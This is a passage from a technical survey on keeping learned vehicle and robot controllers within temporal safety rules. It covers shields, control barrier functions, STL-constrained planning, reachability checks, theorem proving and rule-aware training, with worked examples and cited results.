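Shields that plan far ahead need a model of the surroundings. Probabilistic logic shields work without one by using logical rules to judge whether an action is safe, but they usually look only one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends these shields to *options*, which are longer manoeuvres such as "drive to the next junction on the left".

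The safety of an option is the probability that all its steps are safe. For four steps that are each safe with probability 0.95, it is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate this probability from experience. After each step, it multiplies the probability that the step was safe by its estimate for the rest of the option, then moves its previous estimate towards the product.

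The shield then multiplies the weight the policy gives each option by the option's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the policy gives two options equal weight and their safety values are 0.81 and 0.20, the shielded policy chooses the first about 80% of the time and the second about 20%. The shield therefore blocks an option completely only if its estimated safety is zero.

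Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering cells occupied by pedestrians. During school hours, pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The large map also had a permanently forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3, like a car that cannot stop at once. The table shows how many fewer violations occurred than with other training methods, averaged over ten training runs:

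| Map | Compared with | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained along with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a shield | almost no violations | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options with a learned penalty for violations | almost no violations | 83% fewer |
| Small | One-step logic shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |
| Small | Options with a learned penalty for violations | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |

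The agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations on the large map, but it never learned to reach the goal. The small map gives a fairer comparison because the agent learned the task there. One-step checks do badly on that map because an agent already next to a pedestrian may be unable to stop, whereas the critic learns to avoid approaching pedestrians.

The tests used noise-free sensors and correct rules, so they did not address wrong perception. The logic program can accept uncertain facts from a neural network, but the critic would then learn from those facts, and its estimates could reflect their errors. The critic's estimates also have no error bound. Engineers had to define the four options, one for each compass direction, in advance.

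An option also keeps control until its own end condition is met. A car that has begun to pass a parked school bus must be able to abandon the manoeuvre when the bus's signals come on, so the engineer has to build that condition into the option. The critic must also learn how often buses switch on their signals while a car is passing, and the recordings it learns from contain few examples.

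## Keeping continuous motion within the rules

The shields in the previous section choose from a short list of actions, such as braking, holding speed and accelerating. Steering and braking are continuous, so a network may output a deceleration of 1.2 m/s² at a steering angle of 3.7 degrees. No finite table can list every such combination. Engineers can instead correct the command with a formula, plan a short trajectory that obeys the rule, compute where the network's commands could take the vehicle, or prove in advance which commands are safe. All four methods need a mathematical model of how the vehicle moves and an estimate of where it is.

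### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state x of the vehicle a number that must not become negative. Suppose the vehicle moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the command, f describes the motion without a command and g the effect of the command. The command then has to satisfy

`∇h·f + ∇h·g·u ≥ −α·h`

The left side is the rate at which h changes. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative. The constant α sets how fast the vehicle may approach the limit. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual controller, which solves a small optimisation problem at every moment:

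`minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to the inequality above`

A network command that satisfies the inequality passes through unchanged. Otherwise the controller applies the nearest command that does.

Take a car approaching a stopped school bus at speed v, with d metres left and a strongest braking of b. A suitable barrier is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/(2b). Its rate of change is −v − v·u/b, so the inequality becomes

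`u ≤ −b + α·b·h/v`

With b = 8 m/s², α = 1 per second and a car still doing 50 km/h at each distance, the limits are

| Distance to the bus | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command if the network proposes holding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.9 m | 2.3 m/s² | 0 |
| 20 m | 7.9 m | −3.4 m/s² | −3.4 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2.9 m | −6.3 m/s² | −6.3 m/s² |
| 12.1 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

The barrier ensures that the car can stop in time only if the car can actually brake at b. On a wet road where the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop. If b is set to 8 m/s², the barrier lets the car hold its speed until 26 metres and then requires only very gentle braking, so the car gets too close to stop in time even though every command satisfies the inequality. The calculation also assumes that the bus is stationary. If the vehicle in front is moving, h has to account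 for how hard that vehicle might brake.

This barrier also enforces only half of the bus rule. At v = 0 the inequality becomes 0 ≥ −α·d, which is true for every command, so the barrier allows a car that has stopped five metres from the bus to set off again.

### Barriers with deadlines

Deadlines need a barrier that depends on time as well as on the state. Its rate of change has an extra term, because h(x, t) can fall even when the vehicle does nothing:

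`∂h/∂t + ∇h·f + ∇h·g·u ≥ −α·h`

For "stop within five seconds", an engineer can start a clock when the automaton for the bus rule enters *Approaching* and set h = 13.9 − 2.78·t − v, in metres and seconds. The permitted speed then falls from 50 km/h to zero in five seconds, and the inequality becomes u ≤ −2.78 + α·h. A car travelling at the permitted speed has to brake at 2.78 m/s² or harder. Once the car has stopped, the barrier changes to h = −v, the continuous form of the *Holding* state, which forbids any forward movement until the signals are off.

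*Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2020) used time-varying barriers to give groups of robots signal temporal logic (STL) tasks, because earlier methods needed too much computation. *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) constructs such barriers from a single expert demonstration.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, give a small example in discrete time. A robot on a line starts at x = −2. It must stay at or above −4 for ten steps and reach 0 or more within five. The barrier is the smaller of x + 4 and x + 5 − t, and the second term drops out at step 6. Leaving aside a smoothing of the minimum, the lowest permitted position is

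| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest x | −4 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

The robot may stand still until step 3 and then has to advance by one unit per step. If its motor is too weak for that, no command satisfies the inequality, and the construction does not rule this out. The barrier also commits the robot to one way of keeping the rule "reach 0 within five steps", although the rule itself would allow a robot with a strong motor to wait until step 4 and then jump to 0.

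Their method covers only part of STL, excluding "or" and temporal operators nested inside one another. The bus rule from the section on temporal logic uses both, so an automaton would have to switch the barriers on and off. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) aims to remove such restrictions by keeping the vehicle inside "spatiotemporal tubes", regions that move and change size over time.

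### Planning by sampling

A barrier corrects one command at a time, so it can push a robot into a position from which the rest of the task takes too long. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few seconds ahead. It finds the sequence of commands that best meets its objective while obeying the constraints, executes the first command, measures the new state and repeats the process.

Exact optimisation over STL formulas is slow, so Zhao and colleagues sample instead. Their planner adds random noise to its current plan to create many variants, 100 in one experiment, and simulates each of them. The cost J of a variant includes a penalty wherever it breaks the barrier inequality. The planner then averages the variants, giving each one the weight

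`W = exp(−(J − J_min)/λ)`

where J_min is the lowest cost in the batch and a small λ concentrates the weight on the best variants. An average of safe plans can be unsafe, for example if half of them pass a rock on the left and half on the right. The planner therefore moves the averaged command to the nearest one that satisfies a linear approximation of the barrier inequality.

They tested this on four simulated Mars rover missions, with 20 trials each. In mission C, the cost function pulls the rover towards a goal that it may be unable to reach without breaking the formula. In mission D, the rover must avoid 13 obstacles and be inside a target circle at some time between the ninth and tenth second. The table gives the percentage of trials that satisfied the formula when the rover's commands had realistic limits:

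| Method | A | B | C | D | Computing time, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier penalty and correction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 s |
| Fixed penalties for violations | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 s |
| Reach-and-avoid costs with a fixed barrier | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 17 s |
| Satisfaction margin as a cost | 100 | 95 | 90 | 55 | 1,061 s |
| Penalty based on the margin, only if violated | 100 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 1,058 s |

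The two methods that use the satisfaction margin are slow because they have to simulate every variant to the end of the mission. The barrier can be checked at each step, so a short horizon is enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two methods, since the researchers switched off one method's preliminary route search and the other's tuning procedure to compare the core algorithms.

The 100% figure for mission A excludes a trial in which no command satisfied the constraint and the planner stopped. Mission D lasts ten seconds but took 18 seconds to compute on a laptop, which is too slow for a moving rover. The other three missions took less time to compute than to drive. Zhao and colleagues prove that a controller enforcing the exact inequality satisfies the formula, but the proof does not extend to the linear approximation. The tests also used known, stationary obstacles and exact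 positions.

### Planning against several predictions

Other road users move, and their next move is often uncertain. Manas and Paschke (2026), in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*, give their planner several predicted paths for each vehicle, such as one in which it yields at a junction and one in which it proceeds. The planner looks for a single three-second trajectory that is safe for all of them. Its main hard constraint, for every vehicle i, prediction m and step t, is

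`distance(own car, vehicle i in prediction m at t) ≥ 1.5 + 2.5 + 0.3 metres`

The 2.5 metres are the radius of a circle that represents the other vehicle, and the 0.3 metres are a numerical buffer. The speed limit of 25 m/s is also a hard constraint. Soft rules set preferred values, such as a clearance of 6 metres or a speed of at most 20 m/s, and add a cost of w·s² if a value is missed by s. If the optimisation fails, the planner drops most of the soft costs, keeps every hard constraint and tries again.

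The table shows results from 300 simulated drives per planner, 50 in each of six highway and junction scenarios. Success means reaching the goal at a reasonable speed without a collision, a rule violation or an aborted plan.

| Planner | Success | Rule violation | Collision | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft rules | 99.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard rules only | 98.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft rules only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 0 |
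| Most likely prediction only | 39.3% | 18.7% | 15.3% | 34.3% |
| Risk-aware, with a plan for each prediction | 45.0% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 44.3% |
| Game-theoretic, with a plan for each prediction | 49.0% | 1.3% | 0 | 49.7% |

The first three rows are the most informative because their planners differ only in how they treat the rules. In a difficult left turn, the planner with only soft rules reached its goal every time but broke a rule in 38% of the drives and collided in 18%. Adding soft rules to the hard ones increased the average minimum clearance from 4.4 to 5.9 metres. The low success rates in the last three rows are partly due to slow computation, because a drive usually ended when a single optimisation exceeded the 600-millisecond limit.

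The winning planner is not fast enough either. It has to produce a plan every 100 milliseconds but took 111 on average, and one plan in 20 took more than 360. In 10.5% of steps, it postponed the optimisation and used a simpler command that it had checked for clearance, mostly because the predictions were ambiguous or many vehicles were nearby.

Manas and Paschke claim no formal guarantee for those steps. An accepted plan satisfies the hard constraints for three seconds if the vehicle model is right and the other driver follows one of the predicted paths. If the driver does something else, the car keeps its distance from the wrong path. There is also no guarantee that a safe plan will still exist at the next step. The collision check treats the planner's own car as a point, so the true number of collisions could be higher than the table shows.

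The hard rules are all invariants. A no-passing zone, by contrast, only adds a large penalty for leaving the lane. If a school bus rule were written the same way, a strong enough incentive to reach the destination could outweigh the penalty for passing the bus.

### When the constraints conflict

Making every rule a hard constraint can leave the optimisation with no solution. The usual remedy is to replace each constraint g ≥ 0 with g ≥ −s, where the slack s ≥ 0 measures how badly the trajectory breaks the rule. To follow a rulebook (the ranking of rules described earlier), the planner first minimises the slack of the top rule. It then fixes that value, minimises the slack of the next rule, and so on.

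*Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints* (Halder, Christ and Althoff) combines such a ranking with reachable sets to prevent collisions with other road users. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues this line of work. Solving a separate optimization problem for each priority level can be too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) groups the slacks into tiers and biases them by priority so that the controller can run in real time.

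Weights in a single optimisation can only approximate a strict ranking. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for each missing metre of clearance and 1 for each metre driven over the lane marking. The planner will still give up a centimetre of clearance if this saves more than ten metres over the marking. This trade may be sensible, and it avoids the extreme choices of a strict ranking, but the engineer has to know that the planner will make it.

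Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, object that many planners relax their rules based only on the interests of the vehicle they control. Their planner searches for compromises in which no road user can gain without another losing. It also bounds the probability of violating the STL rules when other road users behave randomly. In two driving scenarios, it recovered usable commands after the original constraints became impossible to satisfy.

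### Run-time reachability and backup controllers

A planner replaces the network's choice of path. Run-time reachability leaves the network in control and computes a set R that contains every position the vehicle could reach in the next few seconds if the network kept driving. If U is the set of positions occupied by obstacles, the switching rule is

`R ∩ U = ∅: use the network; otherwise: use the backup controller`

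Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle half a metre away, and the network's speed commands could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22 m/s. After two seconds the robot will be 0.36 to 0.44 metres ahead, short of the obstacle. After three seconds the range is 0.54 to 0.66 metres, so of a two-second and a three-second check, only the three-second one triggers the backup. If the robot's starting position is uncertain by 10 centimetres either way, the two-second range grows to 0.26 to 0.54 metres, and the shorter check triggers the backup too.

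Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tried this on a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner. Its neural network had learned to make a left turn from 100 obstacle-free demonstrations, and the researchers then added obstacles. Every 0.2 seconds, the tool POLAR-Express enclosed the network's possible outputs between polynomials and computed the robot's reachable set. When this set touched an obstacle, a hand-written controller steered the robot around it anticlockwise until the network's path was clear again. The robot got past both single and multiple obstacles.

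Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings but took more computing time, and the approximation errors accumulated. When the researchers increased the lookahead from 10 steps to 30, the backup's share of the driving time rose from 27% to 32%, partly because the larger sets touched obstacles that the robot would not have hit.

The weakest point is Yang and colleagues' assumption that the backup could always steer the robot to safety and back to a state from which the network could continue. A stronger rule would let the network act for another step only if the backup could still avoid every obstacle afterwards. The calculation also treated the robot's estimated position as exact, and the obstacles stood still. For moving traffic, U would have to contain every place another vehicle could reach, and that area would soon fill the road ahead.

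*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes GUARDIAN, a filter that uses reachability and allows for errors in the estimated state. It works only if the vehicle has a single command, such as steering alone, and it becomes slow when the state has many dimensions.

Manas and Paschke save time with a much cruder reachable set. They compute how far their car could travel at full acceleration and ignore vehicles that will be out of range. A car doing 10 m/s could cover 13.6 metres in one second. With the required clearance and a margin added, only vehicles within 18.4 metres of its current position could affect the distance constraint at that moment. This leaves out only constraints that the car could not break, so the planning problem stays the same. The method cut the average planning time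 from 153 to 111 milliseconds.

### A proof for highway driving

Approximation errors also limit how long a reachability guarantee can last. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch puts the practical limit at a few seconds, which is too short to draw conclusions about a whole journey. Theorem proving avoids this limit by showing that every safe decision leaves the vehicle in a state where another safe decision is possible.

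Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to do this for a car on a single lane. For a car that follows another, an acceleration a is safe if

`gap > v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f) + (a/b + 1)·(½·a·T² + v·T)`

Here v and v_f are the speeds of the car and of the vehicle in front, and T is the longest time between two decisions. The car can always brake at b or harder, and the vehicle in front brakes at no more than b_f. The formula applies if the car would still be moving after T seconds, and a simpler version applies if it would stop earlier. The right side expands to the RSS distance from the section on temporal logic, but uses the acceleration that the network proposes instead of the largest possible one.

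With the earlier values (both vehicles at 30 m/s, b = 10 m/s², b_f = 10.5 m/s² and T = 0.3 seconds), a car 13 metres behind another has these options:

| Action | Required gap | Safe at 13 m |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at b or harder | 2.1 m | yes |
| Hold speed | 11.1 m | yes |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 16.0 m | no |

The 2.1-metre gap is the difference between the two stopping distances. KeYmaera X proves that a car with more than this gap will still have more than the required gap after any permitted action, whatever the vehicle in front does within its limits. The same argument applies at every later decision, so the guarantee has no time limit. A similar condition covers a car with another behind it.

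The proof covers any controller, including any network, whose actions satisfy the condition. Engineers can check the condition during the drive, which takes only a little arithmetic, or try to prove beforehand that a particular network always satisfies it. Prebet and colleagues did both with networks they had trained in a highway simulator. In 1,000 runs in which the vehicle in front braked hard, the first network, which had rarely encountered emergency braking in training, crashed 996 times. It never crashed when they added either a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with braking or a shield that picked the safe action the network ranked highest.

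A second network, trained with frequent emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 random tests. But a verification tool found 11,059 regions of inputs in which this network chose an unsafe action, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking vehicle in front.

The same study shows that a proof can fail when the real dynamics differ from the model. In the simulator's original settings, the action called "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s instead of slowing the car. If a car was moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. The proof did not apply to such a car, so the researchers changed the settings to match the written specification.

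The assumptions about other traffic are also narrow. The vehicle in front may brake at any moment but cannot reverse, and nobody changes lanes. If a van cuts in six metres ahead at equal speed, the car can still brake safely, but if the gap is only one metre, the car starts outside the theorem's conditions. An error in the measured distance has a similar effect. If the 13 metres in the table are really 11, the check permits holding speed even though it is no longer safe.

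### Allowing for perception error

If the only uncertainty is an error of at most 2 metres in the distance, the engineer can subtract 2 metres from the measured value before checking the condition. Errors in speed or direction are harder to handle, because they also change how much a command will help. Dean and colleagues therefore developed the measurement-robust barrier function, which evaluates every term at the estimated state and adds a correction:

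`∇h·f + ∇h·g·u − ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·‖u‖) ≥ −α·h`

The estimation error is at most ε, and the three constants are the maximum rates at which ∇h·f, α·h and ∇h·g change with the state. An error of ε therefore changes each term by at most ε times its constant, so the original inequality still holds at the true state.

In the school bus example, a pure distance error affects only α·h, so L₂ = 1 and the other constants are zero. With ε = 2 metres and a measured distance of 20 metres, the car has to brake at 4.6 m/s² instead of 3.4.

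Now suppose that the speed is uncertain as well, and that the combined error can reach 1 in metres and metres per second. For speeds up to 50 km/h, the constants are about 1, 2 and 1/8. For a car that appears to be standing still, the inequality becomes

`d ≥ 3 + |u|/8`

A car that appears to have stopped 2.5 metres from the bus therefore has no permitted command, not even staying where it is. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the controller break the inequality for a large penalty, which keeps it working but gives up the guarantee in exactly these cases. Their theorem also assumes that each image determines the state uniquely, which is false whenever a truck hides a pedestrian. They tested the method on a simulated Segway.

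*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) treats an error in the estimated state as a small error in the command the vehicle carries out. It protects against this error with two parameters, but setting them too high makes the command swing wildly after tiny changes in the state. Another approach, like the conformal shield, accepts only commands that are safe in every state the vehicle might be in, so a robot that can't tell which side of its path a pole is on may hesitate or stop.

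Rober and colleagues propose a compromise. Their filter takes the worst case for everything that does not depend on the command but evaluates the command's effect only at the estimated state:

`min over possible states s of [∇h(s)·f(s) + α·h(s)] + ∇h·g·u ≥ 0`

The robot can then commit to one side of the pole. After choosing a command, a program checks whether an error in the command's effect could use up the remaining slack. If not, the original inequality holds at the true state. A second version replaces the minimum with a neural network and fine-tunes the network in simulation. This version is faster and less cautious but has no guarantee.

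Both versions avoided collisions in simulations of a simple robot and a drone, where other robust filters either failed or were too cautious. The neural version also guided a four-legged Unitree Go2 through an obstacle field even though its position estimate drifted. An ordinary barrier function led to a collision under such drift.

All these filters need a bound on the error. Conformal prediction could provide one, but as with forecasts, a bound for one moment does not cover a whole drive. A bound in metres also does not cover a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. The remote worker's "No" in Austin would have switched off any barrier in front of the bus, whatever the value of ε.

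## Training and steering learned policies to follow temporal rules

A shield or barrier corrects a network's commands but leaves the network unchanged, so a network that learned to creep forward behind a school bus keeps producing commands to do so. Engineers can instead build a temporal rule into the network's training, or use the rule to choose among the actions the network generates.

### The satisfaction margin as a training signal

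Gradient descent trains a network by computing how a loss changes with each of the network's parameters, then shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss can be based on the satisfaction margin, since a larger margin means that the trace satisfies the rule more clearly. But the margin of an "always" rule is the minimum over all moments in the trace, so training corrects only the worst moment, and the correction jumps to another moment as soon as that one becomes the worst.

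The usual remedy is a smoothed minimum:

`smooth min(x₁, ..., xₙ) = −γ · ln(e^(−x₁/γ) + ... + e^(−xₙ/γ))`

A small γ keeps the result close to the true minimum, and a larger one spreads the correction over more moments. Take the robot from the section on temporal logic, which had to stay at least two metres from a person and came within 1.6 metres. With γ = 0.5, the corrections are shared out as follows:

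| Step | Distance | Margin | Share of the correction, exact minimum | Share, smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 m | 3.0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.1 m | 1.1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.6 m | −0.4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2.4 m | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

If an update moves each point away from the person by 0.6 metres times its share, the distance at step 3 increases to 2.08 metres and the robot follows the rule. But the smoothed margin is still negative, at −0.14, so training keeps adding clearance.

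Smoothing therefore makes the check for "always" conservative, but the smoothed maximum used for "eventually" can count a violation as a success. At γ = 0.5, if the margins at two steps are both −0.2, the trace violates the rule, but the smoothed maximum is 0.15, which counts as success. The error can reach γ·ln n for n steps, or 2.6 metres for 200 steps at the same γ. Reducing γ shrinks the error but brings back the jumping corrections.

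In *GradSTL*, Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025) defined the smoothed margin in the theorem prover Isabelle. They proved that the formula for its derivative is correct for every positive γ, and that the margin's sign agrees with the true-or-false verdict in the limit as γ shrinks to zero. The second theorem does not rule out the false success above, which arises at a fixed γ. Isabelle also generates the program code from the definitions, which avoids mistakes from rewriting them by hand.

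GradSTL covers all of STL and accepts measurements taken at irregular times, while the most similar earlier libraries assumed equal spacing. Suppose a rule requires something to happen between 5 and 10 seconds from now, and the measurements come at 0, 2.3, 3.9 and 7.7 seconds. At each later measurement, the program subtracts the elapsed time from the window, giving [2.7, 7.7], [1.1, 6.1] and then [−2.7, 2.3]. The last window contains zero, so the measurement at 7.7 seconds counts.

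In the case study, a simulated medical robot had 50 seconds to spend five seconds at a medicine cabinet, then five at a patient's bedside, and return to its dock, without speeding or touching the furniture. The initial path ran through obstacles, but after 500 updates it satisfied the formula. The updates changed only the coordinates of this path and did not train a network that could plan others. The formula applied only at 50 sampled points, so Chevallier and colleagues placed more of them where the initial path crossed the furniture.

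In *Bridging Perception and Planning*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the smoothed margin. Their planner, S-MSP, turns images from several cameras and an STL formula into a path for a robot in a simulated factory. The loss combines the deviation from an expert's path with the margin. S-MSP satisfied its formulas more often than a network without specialised parts for different temporal operators. To keep training stable, the researchers left out "not", "if ... then" and "until", and did not allow one temporal operator inside another, so their formulas cannot express either half of the bus rule.

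### Automata and fuzzy logic as network layers

An automaton can replace the margin in training. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) represents the automaton as one matrix per input symbol, with a 1 wherever that symbol leads from one state to another. It uses these matrices to update the state probabilities in much the same way as NeSyA, the event detector described earlier. The matrices stay fixed while training adjusts the perception network that supplies the symbols.

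In the bus example from the section on event detection, the car sets off in the third frame, and the probabilities of active signals in the three frames are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. *Violation* has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If an annotator has marked the recording as a violation, the loss is −log 0.54. Training raises the second and third readings, the second more strongly because it is lower. It does not adjust the first reading, because active signals in the second frame leave the automaton in *Holding* whatever the first frame showed. The network thus learns to recognise active signals in individual frames from a single label on the whole recording.

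On the CAVIAR surveillance videos, DeepDFA reached an average F1 of 0.85 ± 0.11, compared with 0.85 ± 0.20 for NeSyA. On image sequences that followed or broke temporal rules, DeepDFA was slightly more accurate than NeSyA when the test sequences were two and three times as long as those in training.

Umili and colleagues also used the layer to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agents' tasks in a small grid included visiting a pickaxe and a gem before a door while never entering lava. They had the automaton but no information about what the objects looked like. When every step of progress through the automaton earned a reward, they did almost as well as agents that received the true symbols, and better than recurrent networks without the automaton. When rewards came only at the end of a task or after a violation, agents whose tasks included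 forbidden cells learned to avoid those cells but failed to reach their goals. Agents with the true symbols did no better.

DeepDFA needs a separate symbol for each combination of propositions that can be true together. The nine propositions for CAVIAR would give 512 symbols, which the researchers cut to 32 by excluding impossible combinations, such as a person walking and running at once. In the worst case, the size of the automaton also grows double-exponentially with the length of the formula.

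Andreoni and colleagues avoid both problems by evaluating the formula directly on the network's outputs, the faster method described in the section on event detection. They compared three kinds of fuzzy logic, which extend "and" and "or" to values between 0 and 1. The choice matters a great deal for long recordings. Suppose that the rule is "the car stays stopped", and the network outputs 0.99 for "stopped" in each of 200 frames:

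| Fuzzy logic | Value of "a and b" | Value of "always stopped" | What training corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | The smaller of the two | 0.99 | Only the frame with the lowest value |
| Product | a × b | 0.13 | Every frame |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | Nothing, because small changes leave the value at 0 |

The researchers counted a formula as satisfied if its value was at least 0.5, so under the second and third logics, a car that probably never moved would count as breaking the rule. The usual equivalence between "p weak-until q" and "(p until q) or always p" also fails under the product and Łukasiewicz logics. If both propositions have the value 0.5 for two steps, the product logic gives 0.69 for the first expression and 0.72 for the second. Software therefore needs a separate definition of "weak until", which the bus rule depends on.

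In tests that combined up to four temporal rules on images of digits and clothing, the choice of logic significantly affected accuracy.

### Steering a planner while it generates motion

A rule can also act after training, while a network generates a path. In training, a diffusion planner receives recorded paths blurred with random noise and learns to remove the noise. To produce a new path, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps. A designer can add a push towards the rule after each step:

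`path ← cleaned-up path + s · gradient of the margin`

The gradient distributes the push as in the table above, so the point 1.6 metres from the person moves most. The network needs no retraining, and the rule can change from one run to the next. If the strength s is too low, the path still breaks the rule, and if it is too high, the path no longer resembles any in the recordings and may be impossible to drive.

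*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris et al., 2026) tested LTLDoG, a 2024 planner of this kind, and found it poorly suited to rules about events. For example, the proposition "the light is on" has a margin of −1 until someone presses the switch, whichever way the robot's hand is moving, so the gradient can't guide the hand towards the switch.

LTLDoG generates future states together with the actions meant to cause them. In simulated manipulation tasks, the generated states satisfied the requested condition in every trial, but executing the actions seldom satisfied it. The planner generated a future in which a drawer closed, along with arm movements that did not close it. A driving planner built this way could satisfy the bus rule by generating a future in which the bus turns off its signals.

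Zoellner and colleagues avoid using the gradient for such events. Their diffusion policy proposes several short action sequences, 32 in the navigation tests, and a second network predicts which propositions will hold after the next change in any of them. An automaton for the rule then scores each sequence. An automaton state that is d transitions away from satisfying the rule is worth γ^d, where γ now stands for a discount factor between 0 and 1. A state from which the rule can no longer be satisfied is worth 0. The robot executes the sequence with the highest expected value and repeats the process.

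Suppose that the robot has to visit A and then B without ever entering C, and that it has visited neither yet. Here are two proposals with invented probabilities:

| Proposal | Next event | Score, γ = 0.5 | Score, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (80%) or C (20%) | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2 | A (50%) or B (50%) | 0.38 | 0.86 |

With γ = 0.5, the robot chooses the first proposal because it expects faster progress, despite a 20% risk of an irreversible violation. With γ = 0.9, it chooses the second proposal, which carries no such risk.

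In a two-dimensional navigation test, the training data contained only trips to single goals. The method still satisfied each of the three complex formulas in all 50 runs, while the best competing method satisfied them in 18%, 12% and 60% of runs. The method also averaged 94.3% on six combined instructions in simulated manipulation and worked on a real robot arm.

The margin's gradient remained useful for geometric limits, such as keeping the arm out of a region. When the researchers used it to adjust the chosen actions, the share of manipulation runs that completed the task without violating such a limit rose from 14% to 92.7%.

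### Logic-VLA

Robot foundation models, which include the vision-language-action models (VLAs) introduced earlier, are large networks trained on many tasks. *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted one of these, π0.5, to accept an STL formula alongside its camera images and verbal instruction. The model was first trained to imitate runs that satisfied their formulas. It then learned from pairs of runs with the same instruction and similar starting positions, in which one run satisfied the formula and the other violated it.

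The tests took place in simulated warehouses, where a drone had to visit target regions in order. The formulas set limits on the drone's coordinates within time windows. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that kept the rule, followed by the percentage that completed the task:

| Policy | Formulas used in training | New formula structures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, which does not receive the formula | 41.3 / 90.5 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
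| Imitation of compliant runs | 61.7 / 87.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
| Imitation plus smoothed margin in the loss | 76.2 / 68.5 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| The same with the margin's weight doubled | 78.8 / 45.0 | 81.8 / 42.0 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Rewarding a larger margin improved compliance but badly damaged the drone's ability to perform its task. Wang and colleagues attribute this damage to changes in behaviour beyond what the rule requires. The average margins on the training formulas support this explanation. The policy with the doubled weight averaged 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, although Logic-VLA broke the rule less often. The loss continues to reward distance from a limit even after the drone is safely inside it, when more distance has no benefit.

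Much of the benefit is possible without a special encoder for formulas. A model trained in the same two stages, but with the formula written into the verbal instruction, satisfied 66.5% of the training formulas and 70.1% of formulas with new numbers, compared with 82.0% and 74.8% for Logic-VLA.

The rules concerned only the drone's own position, so the tests do not show whether a VLA could follow a rule about something it has to recognise, such as a bus's signals. The simulator also updated the drone's position directly, which left out most of the difficulty of flying.

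### STeP

*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rule outside the learned policy. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4, translates the verbal instruction into an STL formula. Software splits the formula into subtasks, each of which keeps the safety conditions that apply throughout. A conventional controller then plans the arm's movements, with the smoothed margin as one of its objectives. If a monitor detects a violation or a missed deadline, the model receives the record of margins and writes a new plan.

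All the tests involved manipulation. The researchers made 49 combinations of constraints and tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. They compared STeP with SmolVLA, a small VLA, and with VLM-MPC-Cost, which had the same structure as STeP but used an ordinary cost function instead of STL.

| System | Task completed | Constraint violated | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
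| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| VLM-MPC-Cost | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |

About three in five of SmolVLA's completed tasks involved a violation. A low violation rate can also be misleading. On tasks that combined several kinds of constraint, SmolVLA broke a constraint in only 14% of cases but completed no tasks.

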